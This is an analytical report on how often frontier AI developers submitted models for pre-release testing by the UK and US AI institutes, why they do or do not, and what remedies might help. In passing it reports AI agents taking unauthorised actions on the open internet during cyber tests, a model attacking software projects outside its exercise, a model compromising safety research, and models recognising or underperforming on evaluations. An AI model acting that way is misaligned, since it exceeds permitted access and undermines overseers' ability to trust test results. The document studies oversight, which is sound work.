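The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists its posts up to 26 October 2026, contains no newer total. The government has said the Trends Report will become a regular publication, so the next edition may include one. CAISI's public reports stopped in June.

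The list of posts also shows that the institute rarely states when it tested a model. The titles and summaries go back to February 2024, when the institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, and they identify only three models as tested before release: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers' documents confirm several more.

A published score doesn't show whether the institute tested a model before release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks. Anthropic has confirmed that the institute had Opus 4.7 before release, but the GPT-5.4 score shows only that the institute tested that model sometime before publishing the comparison.

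### Which releases to count

To calculate fairly what share of models developers submitted, one needs a list of releases compiled without regard to who tested them. Otherwise the list would favor well-documented submissions and omit releases whose developers said nothing about testing. The Future of Life Institute provides a usable list, because each edition of its index examines one flagship model per company. The last two editions together cover ten American models. For each edition, the institute searched the companies' published documents and sent the companies a questionnaire that asked about outside testing before deployment.

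The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before that summer's disputes. The table therefore also includes eleven later launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are a less neutral sample, since some are well known because a government intervened.

A model counts as submitted if its developer or a government has named it and confirmed that the UK institute, CAISI or an unnamed part of the US government had it before the public did. Versions of a model that launched together count once. "Not disclosed" applies to models in the index, for which the Future of Life Institute looked for outside testers and found no mention of that government. "Not established" is a weaker finding, meaning that launch announcements and press accounts do not confirm a test, though a long system card might.

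| Model | Release | UK institute before release | CAISI or another US agency before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagships in the index** | | | |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No, only afterwards | Not disclosed |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes | Not disclosed |
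| xAI Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Yes | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta Muse Spark | By June 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| **Later launches** | | | |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Yes | Yes, agency unnamed |
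| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Yes | Not established |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No (Mythos 5.1) | Not established |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | Not established |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Not established | Not established |
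| Google Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | Not established | Yes, agency unnamed |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | By December 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| **Outside the count** | | | |
| Six models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | 2025–2026 | None disclosed | None disclosed |

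Microsoft has no row because neither edition grades it and none of the later launches is its own.

The count of submitted models excludes GPT-5.6 because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes previewing the models' capabilities to the US government, which is less than testing them. The count includes Gemini 4 Argon because Google announced early access for the US government, though the agency that received it may not have been CAISI. The contents page of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists a section on the UK institute's cyber tests and another on its alignment tests, but none on tests by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI did not test the model but doesn't establish it.

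### The share with a disclosed submission

Four of the index's ten flagships (40%) have a disclosed submission. With the later launches included, eight of 21 (38%) do. The share differs sharply between companies.

| Developer | Index flagships with a disclosed submission | All releases in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 of 2 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| OpenAI | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Google | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
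| Meta | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| xAI | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have submitted a smaller share of their models over time, from all four of their flagships in the index to three of nine later launches. The decline may not be real, because only one of the six apparent gaps, Mythos 5.1, is confirmed. The system card for any of the other five could disclose a submission. The index is better evidence on this point because the Future of Life Institute checked every model in it the same way.

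The eight disclosed cases are a lower bound on the number of models submitted. The upper bound, which also counts every model whose status is unknown, is much higher.

| Tester | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 7 of 21 (33%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| CAISI or another US agency | 4 of 21 (19%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Either government | 8 of 21 (38%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |

The upper bound on the share of models submitted to at least one of the two governments is 100%, because no developer in the table has publicly ruled out both for any model. For example, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK institute too late to count, but has never disclosed whether the US government had it.

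The true share is probably above the lower bound, because some tests are not publicly reported. The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra became public only through the Cabinet Office, and CAISI has tested models that it does not name. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including those from some tests by CAISI and the UK institute.

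It is also very unlikely that every unknown case was a submission. Meta named eight outside organisations that worked on Muse Spark, all of them private. It would normally have no reason to leave out a government, which would be the most impressive name on the list, unless the government had asked for secrecy. Google's silence is weaker evidence, because it did not disclose the UK institute's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro until reporters asked.

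#### Minor updates

The share also depends on what counts as a new model. One rule would exclude releases with version numbers 0.1 or 0.2 above the first model of their generation. This would remove Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6.2 Astra and the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos. None of these five has a disclosed submission, so the share would rise to eight of 16 (50%) overall and four of eight (50%) among the index's flagships.

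This rule makes developers look better than they should, because it treats Mythos 5.1 as a minor update despite the model's unusually strong cyber capabilities. Developers choose version numbers for marketing, and an institute worried about hacking would have wanted to test Mythos 5.1 more than many models with rounder version numbers.

Some updates are minor. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while its programming tool kept the July versions under the same names. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company reran its own capability tests and left the risk ratings and safeguards unchanged. A small institute could reasonably skip testing such a model. Counting this update and the two later previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro as releases would lower the share to eight of 24, or 33%.

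Counting system cards works no better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix added on 22 September. A week later OpenAI added another appendix, on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and are therefore a new product but not a new model. Counting by card would combine Astra, Sol and Luna into one submitted release, giving a share of eight in 20, or 40%. Cards can also omit versions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the more powerful Pro.

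The inclusion rule leaves three confirmed submissions out of the table. Anthropic gave both institutes early access to safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the UK institute had a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. Adding these three would raise the share to 11 of 24, or 46%, but a fair count would also have to add the other models released in the same months, whether or not anyone had confirmed a test.

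Under all of these rules, the disclosed share is between a third and a half. The undisclosed cases create much more uncertainty than the choice of rule, because they could raise the share to as much as 100%.

#### What a "yes" leaves out

A disclosed submission may involve much less testing than readers assume. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the unauthorised actions it reported in August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, says it could resume most of its evaluations only that week, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. GPT-6 Astra came out during the pause. The institute tested it before release, but may have done so without its most demanding cyber exercises, unless it had finished them before the pause began.

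A model tested before its public release may already have been in use inside the company for months. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad internal deployment. Meta reported that private testers finished testing Muse Spark before most of its staff could use it. The table would show a government test for OpenAI and none for Meta, although Meta's testers finished at an earlier stage of internal use.

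A "yes" also doesn't mean that the result was favourable. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, notes that the UK institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic published this finding, but Simula's researchers thought it had put setbacks like this under a reassuring headline. The card is still more useful than one that only names the institute, because readers can judge the finding for themselves.

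### Two published assessments

Two independent studies have scored companies on outside testing, and neither measures quite the same thing as the table.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades the 15 companies that signed the 2023 commitments and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched for evidence up to the end of 2024, and accepted only what the companies themselves had published. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

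The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta scored 66.7% and Apple came last with 13.3%. The study did not cover xAI, which had not signed.

Three of the indicators measure whether a company does internal red-teaming, whether it uses external red-teamers, and whether the exercises cover all the listed risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the third. None of the three measures government testing, because a company can earn the point for external red-teaming by hiring a private firm, as the commitments allow.

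The indicator on sharing information with governments comes closer. Again only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, 2 of the 16 companies (12.5%). Many of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, do not compete at the frontier, so this figure is not directly comparable with the table's 38%. Among the five signatories that this section covers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft), two passed, or 40%. OpenAI and Anthropic also made all the disclosed submissions among the index's flagship models.

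The two companies passed because they had signed memoranda giving the American institute access to their models, not because they had submitted any particular model. By that standard, Google and Microsoft qualified in May 2026, when CAISI announced its agreements with them, and they could have done so without submitting anything. The method can also miss real submissions. Google failed the indicator even though it had reportedly let the UK institute test a model by April 2024, because Wang and colleagues did not count press reports. They acknowledge that the low scores they gave partly reflect secrecy.

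The table's first ten rows come from the second study. The Future of Life Institute's indicator on external testing covers who tested a model before deployment, how much access they had and for how long, and whether they could publish freely. Seven outside reviewers considered this indicator and five others when grading each company's risk assessment. Companies receive no separate grade for external testing.

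| Developer | Model in the July 2026 edition | Outside testers named | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Both institutes, and private groups including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular | C+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | C+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Eight private organisations | D+ |
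| xAI | Grok 4.1 | None specified | D- |

Google got the same grade as OpenAI without naming any government tester, so the grade is a poor guide to submissions to governments. Giving them the same grade is still reasonable for an index about risk assessment as a whole, because a private laboratory can be better at biology than a government one, and both companies reported giving outsiders at most two to three weeks of continuous access.

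In the index's own evidence, government testers have one advantage, which is financial independence from developers. OpenAI and Google pay private evaluators, and both say that payment does not depend on the results. OpenAI listed CAISI, the UK institute and METR as having no financial ties to it. The reviewers saw developers' payments as a limit on testers' independence, which is a reason to count government tests separately.

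### Each developer's record against its own promises

A developer that has submitted few models has not necessarily broken a promise, because most of the promises are loose. The developers with the worst disclosed records also promised very little about government testing.

**xAI** signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to explain any government role in testing. It told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, with access to a version without safeguards. That is longer than OpenAI or Google reported, but xAI did not name the testers, so nobody can check the claim. The model card for Grok 4.1 does not specify any outside testers, and xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire. These omissions fall short of the Seoul promise, but they do not break any promise to submit models for testing. Both models came out before xAI signed its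 agreement with CAISI in May 2026, so they do not show whether it honours that agreement.

**Meta** promised the White House that outsiders would red-team its major models. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing of Llama 4 before deployment. Meta might have broken its promise if Llama 4 was powerful enough for the commitments to apply and no outsiders tested it, but the lack of any mention doesn't prove that none did. Meta's record on Muse Spark is much better and appears to satisfy the promise without any government involvement. CAISI has announced no agreement with Meta.

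**Microsoft** has made promises but has no comparable record of submitting models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced its agreement with the company, and the UK institute announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate dangerous capabilities and test safeguards. Neither announcement names a model. Microsoft appears in the index's evidence as a tester, because its AI Red Team examined GPT-5 for OpenAI.

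The commitments described earlier do not require the leading Chinese developers to submit models to the British or American institutes. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that a research academy under China's industry ministry had tested GLM-4.6 for general safety issues. Z.ai had therefore submitted a model to a state body. It said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM 5 before deployment, which is a worse safety record but clearly answers the question in the Seoul text. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign at Seoul, and the index found no mention of outside testers for their models.

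Western governments test many Chinese models without needing the developers to submit them, because the developers publish the weights. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. CAISI had by then halted its own public reports, but some of its work still reached the public through the institute.

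Google has made the most specific promise to Britain, which is to give it priority access under a memorandum of December 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two months later, and in its answers about its testers, Google named three private firms and no government. The UK institute may still have received the model, but the memorandum doesn't require public confirmation, so the public record doesn't show whether Google is keeping its promise.

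**OpenAI** has submitted at least three major models since August 2025, two of them to both institutes. This is more than its Preparedness Framework requires, since the framework leaves outside testing largely to the company's judgement. It is unclear whether OpenAI submitted GPT-5.6 or the September releases other than Astra, but failing to submit them would not breach the framework.

**Anthropic** has the most disclosed submissions in the table and the clearest refusal. In July 2026 it gave the UK institute Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Fable 5. Less than six weeks later it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, though it had not promised Britain that it would submit either model.

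Anthropic made a more demanding promise to the US government that summer, to give it early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Going by Anthropic's account of its hacking abilities, Mythos 5.1 is such a model, but the company did not say at launch whether US officials had tested it first.

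## Why developers submit models or hold them back

Developers have promised little about government testing, so promises alone cannot explain which models they submit. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that the UK institute had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. This brings disclosed submissions to at least nine of the 21 major American releases since March 2025, and eight of the nine came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and neither Meta nor xAI has disclosed a submission.

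Outsiders have to infer developers' reasons from the developers' statements, reporters' unnamed sources, and a few patterns that anyone can measure, such as launch dates. The statements are the easiest to find, but developers have an interest in how their decisions look.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how competition and the value of a test affect the decision. Suppose a new model has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cost its developer 50, in any unit of money, if someone found it after launch. A government test that always catches the flaw saves the developer 5 on average. The test takes three weeks, and each week of waiting costs 1 in lost sales. The developer loses another 4 if a rival launches without waiting. The delay therefore costs 3 without such a rival, which is less than the test saves, but 7 with one, which is more.

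A developer that submits its model alone loses 2 (5 − 3 − 4). If a rule makes both companies wait, neither takes customers from the other, and each gains 2 (5 − 3). Both companies would prefer the rule to no testing, but neither wants to submit its model alone.

A promise might work as well as a rule, depending on how much the rival gains from breaking it. If the rival gains all 4 that the other company loses, it earns more by launching early (4) than by waiting (2), so it will break the promise unless someone enforces it. If it gains only 1, because most of the lost customers buy nothing or go elsewhere, it earns more by waiting, as long as it trusts the other company to wait too.

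If the test catches only two in five such flaws, its value falls to 2, and each company loses 1 even under the common rule (2 − 3). In this example, a common rule benefits the developers only if the test is worth more than 3 to them, and a developer would submit alone only if it were worth more than 7. These figures exclude harm to the public, so a rule that leaves each developer 1 worse off could still be worthwhile if it spares other people a larger loss.

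The result changes if testing runs while the developer is preparing for launch by arranging computing capacity, finishing the product and writing its documentation. If two of the three weeks of testing overlap with this work, the test delays the launch by only one week. If the rival's gain shrinks in proportion to the delay, the developer has a net gain of about 2.7 from submitting when its rival does not. If all three weeks overlap, it gains the full 5 whatever its rival does.

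| What the developer does | Test worth 5 | Test worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submits alone, with a three-week delay | −2 | −5 |
| Waits three weeks under a rule that also binds its rival | +2 | −1 |
| Submits alone, with a one-week delay | About +2.7 | About −0.3 |
| Submits alone, with no delay | +5 | +2 |

Early testing has a drawback that the table omits, because the testers receive an unfinished model and may miss flaws that appear later. Even if this reduces the value of the test from 5 to 3, the developer still gains more from an early test with no delay (3) than from a later one under the common rule (2). But if the testers find a serious flaw just before launch, the developer again has to choose between waiting and going ahead, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

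### The race to launch

Developers face rivals that launch within days of them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and both companies launched models on 22 September 2026. Anthropic made four major launches from 9 June to that day, an average of 35 days apart. The UK institute's deepest tests take several weeks, so testing every model that thoroughly would fill much of the time between launches.

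Testing periods are often short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. Apollo found little misbehaviour but said this was not strong evidence either way, partly because the testing period was short.

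It is harder to show that these periods are shrinking, or that competition is the cause. Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues mention that some recent tests have been longer. The institutes do not routinely publish how long their tests last, so outsiders cannot measure a trend.

Developers also accept delays for other reasons. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days at the government's request, and it initially restricted Astra's use inside the company before giving staff wider access. Government testers could use such periods with little effect on the launch date. Competition is therefore a good reason for a developer to resist extra delay, but a much weaker reason to refuse a test that fits within a delay it has already accepted.

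### What a result is worth to the developer

Developers would be more willing to wait for government test results if the results clearly showed whether to launch, but government tests have no public pass mark. Developers set such marks for some of their own tests. OpenAI, for example, uses a threshold of 31% on a set of virology questions, based on human experts' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, which contributed to its "High" rating for biological risk. The UK institute found that the same model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in seven of ten attempts, but no published rule ties that result to a decision.

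The AI Security Institute said that deciding in advance which test results would cross a danger threshold was a longer-term ambition. The classified threshold in the American order of June 2026 only determines which models the government asks to see early, so crossing it does not mean a model has failed a test.

Tests of unfinished checkpoints are also hard to use. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version with fewer restrictions, all with the filters for biological risk switched off. Such tests help measure what the model knows, but they don't show whether the safeguards will work at launch. Capabilities can also change, as they did between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Early testing is still reasonable because developers have time to fix a problem only if they learn of it before the model is finished.

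Testing is also less valuable to a developer when the findings are unpublished, because the developer has no public report to reassure customers with. CAISI has stopped publishing such reports. The developer can summarise the findings itself, but readers then have to trust the company that made the model.

OpenAI reports in its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that models may recognise tests or underperform on them, which makes good results less reassuring.

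Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with too little time or information may also overestimate how dangerous a model is. This matters more to developers now that American officials have halted one launch and limited another.

The AI Security Institute has a reasonable reply to much of this. It argued that its tests encourage developers to make their best efforts, though they don't guarantee safety. It also expected the science to improve faster if several groups worked on the same problem from different angles. Repeated tests let a government follow changes over time, so even a test that reveals little about one launch can be useful as part of a series. The institute built its Trends Report from two years of tests.

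But much of this benefit goes to governments and the public, while the developer bears the losses from waiting. In the invented example, a test could be worth 5 to society but only 2 to the company submitting the model, so the company could decline even if it agreed with everything the testers said.

### Secrets and deeper access

The access that makes a test more reliable also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access:

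- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they can examine the whole system and train it further.

Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, because an outsider can use the model's output probabilities to work out details of its size and design. Testers who study a company's safety filters learn how to get past them, which would help an attacker if the information leaked. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

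The concern that testers might leak information is mostly hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues call such leaks unlikely and list protections that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, confidentiality agreements, and on-site reading rooms. They suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the risks, since companies often volunteer for outside tests that no law requires. This inference goes too far because companies that volunteer for a test also choose how much access to give, so their consent does not show that they would accept more.

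When Apollo tested OpenAI's Astra, for example, it could read Astra's reasoning but not that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on some measures. OpenAI had some reason for caution, because competitors can learn from a model's reasoning, but the restriction made it harder to tell whether Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Governments also want to keep some of their test questions secret. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's internal tool-using traffic, including evaluations. Monitoring outside testers in the same way would protect the company against misuse, but it would also let the company see the government's questions.

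Testing can also cause harm. After AI agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet during the UK institute's cyber tests, Anthropic reportedly paused some external cyber evaluations. The pause is more direct evidence of a developer holding back than general worries about trade secrets, though it concerned the safety of the tests. Better isolation of the tests would deal with that problem without reducing testers' access to the model.

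### Demands from several governments

A developer that satisfies one government may annoy another. Nick Clegg raised an early version of this problem in 2024, when he objected on Meta's behalf to separate requirements in every jurisdiction. By 2026 developers faced the harder problem of which government to put first, as the White House's September request to delay British testing showed. Unnamed officials on both sides confirmed that request to reporters, but neither company has said whether the request changed a decision.

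In the invented example, if two governments each want three weeks for testing, one after the other, the wait doubles to six weeks. If the second test adds nothing, each developer loses 1 (5 − 6), even when its rival also waits. The second test would have to be worth at least 1 to each developer for them to break even.

Governments can spare developers most of this burden by testing at the same time. The two institutes tested o1 jointly, and both had access to GPT-5.5 before its launch. OpenAI also gave Britain early access to Astra the same month the White House's request became public. However, developers have little control over whether governments cooperate.

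### The testers' limited staff and time

An institute may not have enough people to test everything a developer offers. The UK's AI Security Institute still has to ration its experts' time, even though Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan. The institute wrote in its early account that experts who probe a model by hand usually try each scenario only once, and that studies with human volunteers take too long to cover every danger.

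Some work also continues after launch. For Astra, the UK institute built a new test based on recent incidents in which models attacked real open-source software projects. When OpenAI published the findings, the institute was still running follow-up experiments to interpret them.

The developer also needs staff to arrange secure access for a test, answer the testers' questions and supervise the work, often in the same weeks as the launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and that both sides use standard terms so they do not have to negotiate every test from the beginning.

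Testers' limited capacity is a good explanation for missing tests of smaller models. OpenAI mentions giving the UK institute GPT-5.6 Sol but not the cheaper Terra and Luna, which makes sense if the testers are busy. But limited capacity doesn't explain the case of Mythos 5.1 well, because the model's hacking abilities would have made it a high priority for testing. British officials were concerned about not getting it, so they evidently wanted to test it.

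### What developers gain

Developers also get free expert help from the institutes. According to OpenAI, the UK institute found that in simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI can act on this finding, for example by advising customers to state such limits clearly. The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic credited to the two institutes in 2025 are further evidence that this help is useful, though they too come from the companies' own accounts.

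Developers can hire private firms to do similar testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used SecureBio to test biology and Irregular to test hacking. Irregular rated Sol about equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Government testers' knowledge of real threats and their financial independence matter most in testing for dangerous capabilities and much less in testing ordinary product safety.

Credibility is a harder motive to demonstrate. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluations increase trust among governments, regulators and the public, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. A company that names a government tester can reasonably expect to look more responsible than one that names no tester. But choosing a government tester over a private one may do little more for a company's reputation, since Google matched OpenAI's risk assessment grade in the Future of Life Institute's index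 without a government tester.

Officials' goodwill has become more valuable to developers since the summer of 2026, when the US government intervened in two model launches. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the request to limit GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the science office. A company that expects more such requests has good reason to show officials its models early, so that a launch does not surprise them.

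Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 even though it had cooperated, so a government's goodwill gives a developer at most partial protection. Wanting that goodwill can also lead a company to withhold a model from foreign testers, if its own government would rather not share it. The US government's goodwill usually matters more to an American developer than the British government's, so when the two conflict, the developer has a reason not to submit the model to British testers.

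### Evidence from delayed launches in Europe

The best data on how developers respond to government rules are about model launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and Britain with its availability in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or missing release.

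The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. Among leading models, Claude 3 Opus had the longest delay. Its web version reached the EU 71 days late, though developers there could build on it immediately. British users never had to wait for the model ranked highest at the time.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. GovAI appears to have counted the EU and Britain separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68.

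Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle to releasing frontier AI in Europe, especially for training on personal data (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). Products that handle images, sound or live video met more difficulty than text products. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its rules on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

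Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the companies held back fewer models from Britain than from the EU. GovAI thinks this is probably because the EU enforces its law more strictly and has been slower to explain how it applies to language models. If so, developers respond to uncertainty about a regulator as well as to the wording of its rules. The delays also became less common over time, perhaps partly because the regulators clarified what they expected.

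The study measures the gap between launch dates in different markets, so it misses any delay that affects all of them equally and cannot show how much government testing delays a launch overall. If OpenAI waited three weeks for the UK institute to test a model and then launched it everywhere on the same day, the study would record no delay. The lower British rate is consistent with the narrower claim that voluntary testing has not led many companies to launch later in Britain than elsewhere.

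The causes the study gives are also less certain than the rates it measured, because the researchers judged the causes from public sources, which can include companies' own explanations. A company might rather blame a regulator than admit that its product was not ready. The data end in May 2026, but the researchers suggested that American national security concerns might now limit European access more than regulation does, citing the export controls on Anthropic's models.

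### Proposed remedies

**Common deadlines** would reduce what a developer loses by waiting while a rival launches. Hassabis's proposal that developers submit models 30 days before launch is the clearest example. In the invented example, a common three-week wait turns a loss of 2 into a gain of 2. A 30-day wait subtracts about 4.3, leaving a gain of only 0.7. The deadline also has to cover most of the competition. If a company outside the rule takes half of the customers at stake, a developer that waits three weeks only breaks even (5 − 3 − 2). An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, though they take fewer customers while their models are some months behind.

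A single deadline also delays a minor update as long as a large advance. Guaranteed access periods could instead vary with the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and models that pose little risk, grey-box access for significant advances, and white-box access for the largest advances or when the launch decision depends on the results. The EU's code of practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it, and the researchers believe their three levels match the standards it mentions.

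The most useful guarantee would probably give testers several weeks with an early checkpoint while the developer prepares the launch, then a few days with the final version and its safeguards. Most of the testing would then not delay the launch, and testers would still catch late changes. Someone would have to decide how much testing each model needs. The developer knows the model best, but it also benefits most from a rating that requires little testing.

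Publishing test results would give developers more credit for submitting models and make the absence of results more noticeable. The institutes could publish which version they tested, for how long, with what access, and whether they finished, while keeping attack methods and classified findings secret. Where results must stay classified, the Federation of American Scientists' proposed independent assessors would add some outside scrutiny, although government agencies would keep the final decision.

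Developers might submit fewer models if they expected bad results to become public. The UK institute's Trends Report avoids that risk by not naming the models, but as a result developers get no credit for taking part. The risk of losing submissions is a better argument for American secrecy than a Semafor columnist's argument that the government's methods are too undeveloped for there to be much to hide. That may be true of the tests, but it does not justify concealing which models the government has tested.

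Publishing a test result also cannot settle what it means. The UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one set of tests because of improved training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Drawing on six cases, Rost (2026) hypothesises in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure stops being an adequate remedy once an AI system can adjust its behaviour to an evaluation. This is a reason not to rely on published scores alone, but publishing a test's dates and conditions would still help readers judge it.

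**Mutual recognition** would let one institute accept another's results instead of repeating the work. This would work well for routine capability tests, because British and American testers already share methods for them, and it would shorten the wait when two governments want to test the same model. It is less suited to classified tests, because each government may have information it will not share. Some repetition is also valuable, since the two institutes formed noticeably different impressions of GPT-5.5.

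Governments would first have to agree on which models and risks the arrangement covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a rough consensus on regulating frontier AI but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope that has often obstructed legislation. The US government would also have to accept British testing before or alongside its own. The reversal that The Straits Times reported in October makes this possible again but does not commit the administration to anything.

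**Legal duties** are the only remedy of these that would bind a developer that expects to lose from testing. They could stop a company from winning customers by breaking a promise it shares with its rivals, and could require a test that is worth more to the public than to the developer. In October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. That is a step towards obligation, but it applies after something has gone wrong and does not require a test before launch.

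The GovAI findings point to a risk for any government that requires testing on its own. If Britain did so and left the terms unclear, some companies might launch there late or not at all. A requirement from the developer's home government would also avoid conflicts between London and Washington. For most frontier models that is the American government, so it is in the best position to impose one.

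A law would need to bind the testers as well. Otherwise, an institute that lacked staff could delay a developer's launch until it had enough people to finish testing. One solution is a fixed testing period, after which the developer could launch unless the testers had found a danger that the law defined in advance. This would require public pass marks, which government tests still lack.
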